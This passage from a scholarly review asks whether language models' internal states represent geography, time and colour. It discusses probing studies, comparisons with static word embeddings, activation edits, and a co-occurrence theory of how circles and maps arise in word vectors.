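| Middle 2 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| South 1 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| South 2 | −4 | 0 | 11 |

The average latitude is 30, and the squared deviations from it add up to 3,696. The squared errors add up to 96 for the country averages and 900 for the other predictor, which gives $R^2$ scores of 0.97 and 0.76. The country averages score higher, even though they contain no information about positions within a country, because nearly all the variation in latitude is between countries.

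To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. The average error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model, but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. Unrelated country features would not allow this, since the probe would have no weight for the missing country, but features for larger regions would. For example, a probe trained without Portuguese towns could still use a feature for southern Europe. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their result.

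The results for US places support the same conclusion. These places are all in one country, so country features cannot explain an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.86, although state features might. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error, so the model's information about dates is not a set of unrelated century labels. A gradual change in vocabulary could still explain this result, because texts about people of the seventeenth century share words with texts about people of the sixteenth and eighteenth.

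### The same probes on word statistics

In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from patterns of word use. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, which learns only from which words occur near each other. Gurnee and Tegmark object that such studies covered only a few hundred cities and that the largest of these language models had only 345 million weights. However, they did not test word statistics on their own sets of names, which are much larger.

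Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison for the world places and the historical figures. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of texts. The vector for "Caspian Sea" is the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea", and no network processes the name. Barenholtz used three standard sets of vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and trained the same kind of probe on the same split of the names.

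The averaged vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For year of death they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79. Word co-occurrence therefore accounts for about half of the variation that the original study decoded.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles connected with it. Paris in France and Paris in Texas then have different vectors. The following table covers only the places and people that have such a vector.

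| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words of the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, words of the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
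| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For year of death, the article vectors' results are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For coordinates, Barenholtz describes the vectors as matching Pythia, but they match only in $R^2$, and Pythia's median error is less than half as large. Because $R^2$ squares the errors, a few predictions on the wrong continent can offset good predictions for most other places, so the two representations fail in different ways.

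Some of the words behind these scores have recognisable links to regions. GloVe vectors for places farther east are more similar to vectors for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for places farther west are more similar to vectors for American universities such as "Purdue". Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "Mozambican". There is a mathematical explanation of how such associations can produce something like a map, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

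### How much order there is within a country

A predictor that is given only each place's true country, and outputs that country's average position, reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any model in the comparison. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the country. This removed all differences between places in the same country, yet it raised $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

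To measure the order within countries directly, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For death years within a century, it was 0.12.

These correlations look low, but a genuine map would also score low if it were blurred. Suppose that each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and that $w$ is the share of the total variance that lies within groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

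$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + 1 - R^2}}$$

For latitude, $w$ is 0.04 and Llama-2's $R^2$ is 0.88, so a blurred map of the same overall accuracy would score $\sqrt{0.04/0.16} = 0.5$.

| Property | $w$ | Llama-2-7B, expected | Llama-2-7B, found | GloVe, expected | GloVe, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude within countries | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Longitude within countries | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
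| Year of death within centuries | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The comparison supports the country-sorting argument for places, because Llama-2's predictions order places within countries less well than a blurred map would, and GloVe's hardly order them at all. It does not support the argument for dates, because estimates with a typical error of about a century could not order people who died in the same century even if they came from a timeline.

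Llama-2's activations also contain more geographic information than the first probe extracts. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting countries right, so differences within countries have little influence on its weights. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything predictable from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its $R^2$ was close to zero, as expected, but its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This seems to be the best evidence in the study that the activations contain geographic information beyond country labels and averaged word vectors.

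Coordinates read from place names are weaker evidence for a single coordinate system. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every representation did worse than always guessing the average position. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 152 degrees. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts describing a location from the training data as memory, and only describing places in withheld regions as reasoning.

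The failure on continents is evidence against a single direction for longitude that holds worldwide, but weaker evidence against a map in another format. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so if a model stored positions as on a globe, a linear probe would find no straight line that tracks longitude.

Time has no such jump, and the results are better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. Llama-2's overall $R^2$ was only 0.19, but the large errors came from the earliest and latest periods, where the probe was extrapolating. In the three middle periods, the median error was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years for a random division of the names. GloVe also did about as well in these periods as on a random division, so this success does not require anything beyond word statistics either.

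Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for new names, cannot show whether a language model has a model of the world or only associations between words. Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the comparison, and larger ones might do better on missing continents. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, because each is already matched to a particular place and they derive from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Averaging word vectors, however, ignores word order and probably understates what word associations can achieve.

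The argument about countries concerns the vertical problem. Being in Egypt is a fact about Cairo, just as its latitude is, so a state that tracks the country may still be about the city. The comparison with word vectors concerns the distality problem. It shows that a summary of word use could carry much of the information. But any information in a text-only model must come from text, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the model's state is about word use.

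### Edits to place codes

Neither comparison shows whether the models use the information. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the directions their probes found. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

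They also switched off two neurons that respond to location and, for each, listed the ten contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. For the first neuron, all ten concerned climate, and in most of them the model had to predict a code from the Köppen system of climate types. For the second, most concerned Europe. The model uses both neurons, but the first may track climate and the second whether a place is in Europe.

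Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the place code in GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two models with fewer than two billion weights. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the models' activations. Then, as in the Othello experiments, they changed the activations in small steps to move the probe's estimate closer to the true location or farther from it.

In one task, a separate classifier predicted the country of each city from the last layer's activations. Moving the estimates towards the true locations made this classifier more accurate, and moving them away made it less accurate, while random noise had no effect. When the researchers edited GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer from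 Japan.

In the other task, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one city in 550. Edits away from it reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates could improve it only slightly.

That is possible, but the asymmetry also has a less interesting explanation. An edit towards the true location stops when the probe's estimate is right, whereas an edit away from it can continue without limit. After 80 steps, the activation may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, which would harm performance on most tasks. Chen and colleagues do not report the effect of a random edit of the same size on this task.

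The study also does not separate location from country, because the output is a country in both tasks. If the probe works by adding up country features, changing its estimate changes those features, and the model's answer changes with them. A better test would use an output that depends on position within a country. For example, one could shift the model's encoded location for Marseille to the north of Paris and ask which of the two cities has colder winters. Even if this worked, it would not settle what makes such an internal state about a place. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) approaches that question through the similarity in structure between activations and the world.

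Later work has edited coordinates and other numbers more directly. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked for activation directions in Llama 2 that predict the model's own answer to questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" The unedited 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct year, 1902. As the researchers moved the activation further along one such direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. Across 100 people, the size of the edit and the stated birth year had an average rank correlation of 0.84. Edits to longitude had a less regular effect.

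The edits also changed answers to questions about other properties. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property the researchers meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In the larger model the gap was wider, 0.85 against 0.58. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui think some directions may encode only how large a number is, whatever it measures. Editing along such a direction could raise a birth year, a population and a latitude alike.

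In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to change one property of a city in Llama-2-7B without changing the others. They patched part of the model's activation for one city, such as Tokyo, into its run on another, such as Paris. If only the continent changes, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The best method separated continent from language, but no method isolated latitude from longitude, and changing one tended to change the other. This result would fit a model that stores a city's region or identity rather than two independent coordinates, but it would also fit a map whose axes do not run north and east. A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), uses only the country, continent and language of cities, and finds that methods can generally separate these.

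Relations between places have received less attention. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sentences placing a town a stated distance from a city. They then replaced some of the activations with those for "near". Replacing activations at the number tokens had the largest effects, especially for long distances. These results are preliminary and concern how the model processes stated distances, not a stored map.

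### Edits to time codes

The newest experiments suggest that models have several partial codes for time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next verb was in the past tense. The year at which the past tense stops being more probable indicates what the model treats as the present. In 13 models, that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

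In one of these models, OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction that controls verb tense. Copying its value from a prompt with another year changes the verb to fit that year. In the early layers, this also worked more than 90% of the time when the value came from a four-digit number that was not a date, so the early state seems to track numbers that look like years.

Simple counts are a strong alternative explanation here as well. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense follows each year in samples of the later training data. The counts place the present in 2023 or 2024, as did the two OLMo2 models trained on that data.

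The same study contains a clear failure of invariance. In 94.6% of cases, a system prompt that specified a new current year changed the year the models gave when asked directly, but it changed the year at which they switched tense in only 1.7%. Both tests concern the current year, but they depend on different internal mechanisms.

Facts that change over time test discrimination, as do the two phrases about the capital of Kazakhstan. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes questions about the same subject in different years. Copying the subject's activation from one year's run into another's made four models favour the answer for the year the activation came from. The models therefore distinguish the two cases, and the difference affects their answers.

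Language models do not seem to use a shared timeline to recall facts that change over time. When researchers estimated the effect of the year from other subjects and added that instead, they got at most about a quarter of the full effect. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) likewise reports that models mainly merge the year into the subject, as if the subject in a given year were a separate entity. A model could do this by storing one fact per period, without any state that represents the date itself.

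### One city under several names

The evidence on invariance is much weaker for places. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Llama-2's activations for a set of cities and tested them on the same cities in new sentences. The classifiers got every property right, including latitude and longitude. But they had already been trained on the right answers for those cities, so they could succeed just by recognising each city's name, which was the same in every sentence.

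On new cities, the classifiers got the continent right 96% of the time, the country 78%, the latitude 18% and the longitude 13%. This fits the country-sorting argument, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because latitude has 122 different values and continent has six, and a near miss counts as an error.

None of these studies compares the model's internal states for "Astana" and "Nur-Sultan", for Cairo's names in English and Arabic, or for "Paris" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle coordinates, uses only English prompts. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares written years in five languages and three date formats, but it looks for a direction in each language, and finding one in every language would not show that the languages share a single direction.

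The article vectors in Barenholtz's study pass this test by design, because someone has already matched each name to an article. A language model has to link two names for one city without that help. If it produced the same state for both, averaged word vectors could not explain the result. But the result would show only that the state is constant for the city, and a state that tracks Cairo's country or climate would be just as constant.

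Researchers have also tended to remove the names that would test discrimination between places with the same name. Chen and colleagues added the district to every city to separate London in England from London in Ontario, and Gurnee and Tegmark deleted most duplicate names from their US set. One could instead keep the name, change the context, and check whether the coordinates a probe reads at "London" shift from England to Ontario.

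To separate location from word use, Barenholtz recommends using places that are not where their names and associations suggest. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is one such place. It belongs to France, uses the euro and appears in texts that mention French institutions, but it lies in South America, about five degrees north of the equator. A model state that sorts places by country or by European vocabulary should put Cayenne too far north and east. If a model placed many such towns correctly, and editing their codes changed its answers about climate or neighbouring cities to match, sorting by country could not explain the result.

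## How word co-occurrence produces circles, timelines and maps

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how word associations can produce the rough map that Barenholtz found in word vectors. The paper proves that if the association between two words depends only on the distance in space or time between the things they name, then vectors trained on those associations form circles, curves or maps. The proof applies to static word embeddings, and the paper also compares its predictions with a language model's activations.

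### From word counts to vectors

The co-occurrence probability $P_{ij}$ is the probability that two nearby words, drawn at random from a text, are the words $i$ and $j$. Karkada and colleagues estimated it from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. If $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$, two words that had nothing to do with each other would co-occur with probability $P_i P_j$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the real figure with this one:

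$$\mathrm{PMI}_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

It is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.69 if they do so twice as often, and −0.69 if they do so half as often. For their proof, Karkada and colleagues use a close approximation that always lies between −2 and 2:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

For words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}$ is 0.67.

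Karkada and other colleagues had shown in 2025 that Word2Vec approximately solves the problem of finding one vector $w_i$ per word such that the inner product $w_i \cdot w_j$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) is as close as possible to $M_{ij}$. With 25,000 words, $M$ is a table of 625 million entries. Vectors with a few hundred entries cannot reproduce it exactly, so the best solution keeps only the table's strongest patterns.

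These patterns are the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector $\phi$ assigns a number to each word so that multiplying the table by $\phi$ only rescales $\phi$, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. The best $d$-dimensional embedding uses the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the coordinate of word $i$ in each dimension is $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\phi(i)$. Predicting the shape a group of words forms therefore requires finding the eigenvectors of their associations.

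### Why the patterns are waves

Karkada and colleagues assume that each word in the group has a position $x_i$, such as a date or a place on a map, and that association depends only on distance:

$$M_{ij} = C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$$

January and February should be as strongly associated as June and July, because both pairs are one month apart. This is called translation symmetry, because shifting every word by the same amount leaves the associations unchanged.

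Take $n$ words spaced evenly round a circle and numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and let $c_d$ be the association between words $d$ steps apart. As a candidate eigenvector, try a wave that completes $k$ cycles on its way round, $\phi(j) = \cos(2\pi kj/n)$. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for word $j$,

$$\sum_d c_d \cos\frac{2\pi k(j+d)}{n} = \cos\frac{2\pi kj}{n} \sum_d c_d \cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{n} \sum_d c_d \sin\frac{2\pi kd}{n}$$

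The last sum is zero, because the words $d$ steps ahead and $d$ steps behind have the same association but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant:

$$\lambda_k = \sum_d c_d \cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}$$

The wave is therefore an eigenvector. By the same argument, the sine wave with $k$ cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. A cosine and a sine of equal amplitude are the two coordinates of a point on a circle.

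The smallest useful example has four seasons. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula becomes $\lambda_k = 1 - \cos(\pi k)$, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 2 for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$. Waves with an eigenvalue of 0 drop out. On only four points, a wave with three cycles takes the same values as a wave with one cycle, apart from the sign of the sine, so the two eigenvalues of 2 belong to one cosine and one sine. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives these coordinates:

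| Season | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 |

The season vectors lie at the corners of a square, in calendar order, and their inner products reproduce the table exactly. The only calendar information in the calculation came from the associations.

In real text, the association between months or between years falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, because neighbouring words have similar values on a slow wave. In suitable units, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency $k$ is proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$, where $\sigma$ measures how far the association reaches. The two strongest components of the month vectors are therefore the waves with one cycle per year, and plotting them gives a circle. Adding a third dimension to the plot brings in faster waves, which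 bend the circle into a saddle shape.

### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

Years form a line with two ends, not a circle. Karkada and colleagues show that the eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The leading wave completes between half a cycle and one full cycle from the first year to the last, depending on $\sigma$. A probe that used only this wave would account for 99% of the variation in the year at half a cycle, where the wave rises throughout, and 61% at a full cycle.

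A probe can do better by adding up several waves. If positions run from −1 to 1, then

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \frac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

A linear probe computes exactly this kind of weighted sum. Even in the less favourable case, three sine waves account for 83% of the variation and ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues fitted a probe to word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. As they added components, its error on the training years fell at about the rate the theory predicts.

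According to the theory, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map. The leading components vary slowly across the map, so a place's region is easier to read off than its position within that region. This partly explains why Barenholtz's probes on word vectors were so poor at ordering places within countries. It can't be the whole explanation, because slowly varying components would still give a blurred map, and the vectors did worse than that within countries. National borders, as well as distance, probably affect how often two place names occur together.

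### Months, years and states

The symmetry assumption fits months well. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested it on a separate sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. They replaced each pair of months' association with the average for all pairs the same interval apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original table. The average cosine similarity between the month vectors and the predicted waves was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months.

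Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months both in their word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve in both. For US geography, they drew the leading components for the 48 contiguous states on a map and compared them with the components that would result if association depended only on the distance between state centres. The two sets look alike for both the word vectors and Gemma. This evidence is weaker because the comparison is visual and the exact theorem does not apply to unevenly spaced states.

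The departures from the predicted shapes have identifiable causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has many articles about them. "May" lies off the circle of months in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, which receives each digit as a separate token, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, and the strongest component for the states reflects whether a state's name has two tokens. These last two effects come from the tokens, which are the proximal stimulus, and have nothing to do with time or place.

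A different kind of training can also produce a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress a list of the words in a passage and then reconstruct it. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" close to the months they occur with. This arrangement helps compression because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". When they gave the network more room, the month vectors became nearly independent of one another and the circle disappeared.

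### Deleting the co-occurrences between months

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle in the right order without data on how often they occur with one another. They set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes each pair's PMI zero, and left the rest of the table unchanged. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words. The inner products between the months' vectors came close to the deleted associations.

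The missing information must have come from other words, and the example of the seasons shows how. We can add one word for each season, say "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", with the same associations as the season's name, and then replace all associations among the four season names with zeros. In the two strongest components of the new table, which have eigenvalues of about 3.24, the season names still form a square in the right order, but its corners lie 0.67 from the centre instead of 1. With ten extra words per season, the distance is 0.92. A two-dimensional embedding leaves out the weaker components needed to reproduce the zeros.

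Real words behave similarly. Karkada and colleagues built a small table from the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without the associations between months, and recovered the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work. They had picked the seasonal words with a method that uses calendar order, which makes the success less surprising. But the error also fell, though more slowly, as they added words chosen at random.

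Their explanation is that many words depend on a shared hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each word $i$ has a peak season $t_i$, such as winter for "ski", and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where $g$ is highest at the peak and falls off on both sides. Suppose that words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives

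$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

where $K$ depends only on the gap between the two peaks. On this account the symmetry is a consequence of the hidden variable and no longer a separate assumption. It also explains why deleting the months' associations does so little. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the months account for only 144 entries in the table.

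Researchers have used hidden variables to explain word embeddings for years. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) assumes that a text has a hidden topic, which drifts at random and makes some words more likely than others. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses hidden binary attributes to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Such analogies still hold when every sentence containing both words of a pair is removed from the training text.

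### Word statistics or the world behind them

These results can be read as showing that word statistics alone are enough to produce a map in the vectors. The proof starts from the table of associations and uses no calendar or atlas. The same mathematics also works where no distance in the outside world is involved. Storan and colleagues applied it to the chords in 371 chorales by Bach and got the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, with a match of 0.98. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to categories, using distance on a tree of word meanings. A large enough collection of writing about a fictional world such as Middle-earth would presumably also yield a map of it.

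The other reading tries to explain why the statistics have this shape, which the theorem leaves open. The obvious explanation is that snow and January both come in winter, so people write about them together, and that neighbouring states share weather, rivers and roads. The time of year is then a common cause of many words, as Dretske's rattlesnake is the common cause of an image and a sound. On this common-cause reading, the vectors carry information about the seasons because the seasons influenced what people wrote. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) interprets its own results this way, saying that embeddings encode "grounded information about the real world". The month-removal experiment fits this reading well, since "ski" and "hurricane" have little connection to the names of months except through their seasons.

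The night sky is a good test of the common-cause reading. Earlier researchers had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and Storan and colleagues looked for the source of this arrangement in text. In their Wikipedia sample, the association between two objects was almost uncorrelated with their closeness in the sky (0.01), because most of the terms usually had other meanings there. In four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45. Vectors computed from the guides placed the objects on a rough sphere, with an average match of 0.55 to their true directions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. The researchers had selected these four from 24 astronomy books because their correlations were significant, so the rough sphere is partly a result of the selection. But the contrast with Wikipedia suggests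 that the pattern appears where writers are describing the sky.

The common-cause reading seems right about where the statistics come from, but it does not settle what the vectors represent. Information passes along the whole causal chain, so the circle of months carries information about the seasons, the habits of writers and the co-occurrence counts. In Australian newspapers, "snow" should be more closely associated with "July" than with "January", and vectors trained on them should reflect this. Such a result would confirm that the weather shapes the statistics, but a vector that tracked only how people write about the weather would show the same pattern.

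The word-statistics reading also leaves open whether the model represents the world. It explains how the map gets into the vectors, but a state can be about something distal even if the explanation of how it arises mentions only proximal causes. For example, a complete account of the light at a toad's eye would predict when its T5(2) cells fire, but that would not show that their firing is about light.

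Even cases where the calendar and the text diverge do not settle whether static word embeddings represent time. The interval from 1916 to 1917 is as long as that from 1816 to 1817, but the kinks in the curve of years show that the word vectors follow the text here. A static embedding is calculated from counts and has no way of correcting them, so the kinks can be described either as a sign that the vectors track word use or as an illusion about time, as with the unevenly lit surfaces. A system that can use context offers a better test because it has some means of correcting a misleading pattern.

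### Limits for language models

Gemma does correct one such pattern. When the prompt is just "May", the activation stays off the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", this distortion fades over successive layers. This is a modest form of discrimination, because the same word produces different activations depending on its meaning. Gemma distinguishes the month from other meanings of the same spelling, but it doesn't separate the month from the way people use its name.

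Karkada and colleagues' proof does not cover this process, because their theorems concern vectors that minimise an error on pairwise counts. Storan and colleagues also regard the step from word embeddings to activations as based on experience, not proof. Even for word embeddings, the simplest version of the proof assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. A weaker assumption makes the proof work, but the predicted component sizes are usually somewhat inaccurate.

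*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) examines how geometry changes from layer to layer. It measures how much each token attends to each other token, averaged over many texts, and uses these averages to predict each token's average activation in later layers. The averages correlate strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why co-occurrence explains so much, but co-occurrence itself gave worse predictions. Early in training, replacing all attention in three Pythia models with such averages did not make next-token prediction worse. Later in training it did, because the models had begun to rely on the particular context. A theory based on pairwise counts therefore probably describes models early in training better than fully trained ones.

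A network can also develop a map without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues gave a small network pairs of US cities and trained it to answer whether one lies, for example, north-west of the other. Each pair appeared only once, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to learn from. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Removing the directions that encoded the coordinates cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 22%. This network developed a map because its task required one, and next-token prediction sometimes requires comparing places too. A language model's map could therefore come from word statistics, the demands of the task or both, and we cannot tell which from its shape alone.

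We also can't tell from the shape how the model uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but works out which month comes six months after August by adding the numbers as in ordinary arithmetic, 8 + 6 = 14, rather than by moving round the circle. It then converts the sum back into a month in its late layers.

The days of the week also form a circle, and in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the gaps between them in the same model. They moved the activation for a weekday steadily round the circle in an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a late hour shifted the activation towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very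 rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, whereas an equally large change in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday therefore does not seem to represent midnight. The co-occurrence theory predicts where the seven words lie, and researchers draw the line through them.

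## Colour similarity learned from colour words

Hues form a circle, as months do. Red shades into orange, orange into yellow, and so on through green, blue and purple back to red. Researchers have compared the way text-only models arrange colour words with this circle, and with the larger space that also includes light, dark and dull colours. The models were trained only on text, written mostly by people who could see.

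### What the standard measures

Most of these comparisons use CIELAB, which gives each colour coordinates for lightness ($L^*$), position between green and red ($a^*$), and position between blue and yellow ($b^*$). Pairs of colours that are equally far apart in this space look roughly equally different to a human viewer.

The coordinates depend on more than the surface. The light that reaches the eye is the product of reflectance and illumination, here $R(\lambda)E(\lambda)$ at each wavelength $\lambda$. The calculation weights this light by three curves, which come from experiments in which people adjusted mixtures of coloured lights until they matched a test light. The first curve, $\bar{x}$, gives

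$$X = k\sum_\lambda R(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,\bar{x}(\lambda)$$

where $k$ is a constant, and the other two give $Y$ and $Z$ in the same way. If $X_n$, $Y_n$ and $Z_n$ are the values for a perfectly white surface under the same light, then for all but very dark colours

$$L^* = 116\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)^{1/3} - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right)^{1/3} - \left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)^{1/3}\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)^{1/3} - \left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)^{1/3}\right]$$

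The cube roots bring the distances closer to the differences people report. Dividing by the values for white cancels the effect of dimming the light evenly.

Two surfaces can have the same CIELAB coordinates but different reflectances. For example, a simplified eye might have one type of receptor that is equally sensitive to two wavelengths. One surface reflects 60% of the first wavelength and 20% of the second, and another reflects 20% and 60%. Under equal amounts of both wavelengths, each surface sends the receptor 0.8 units of light. If the first wavelength doubles in strength, the surfaces send 1.4 and 1.0 units, and the eye can tell them apart. Human eyes have three types of receptor for colour, but two surfaces can still match under one light and differ under another.

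Matching CIELAB therefore means matching human responses under a standard light, and matching reflectance only indirectly. How much this matters depends on what colours are. Some philosophers hold that being red is a disposition to look a certain way to normal viewers, which makes human responses the right standard. Others identify colour with reflectance, and on their view CIELAB is only a proxy for colour.

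### Eighteen colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) took its colour words from a survey of 51 speakers of American English. Each speaker named 330 chips from the Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples, with one word per chip. The speakers used 122 words, 18 of them often enough for the main analysis. The researchers placed each word at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name.

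They then collected activations for the words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models released between 2018 and 2020. Each word appeared either by itself, in random sentences from the web, or in 366 fixed sentences about various objects, such as "the skirt is red".

Their first comparison uses no probe. It checks whether the model and CIELAB agree on which of two colour words, such as "orange" and "green", is closer to a third, such as "red". The score, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of such comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second comparison uses a linear probe, scored by selectivity, which here is the drop in explained variation when the researchers shuffle the chips' coordinates.

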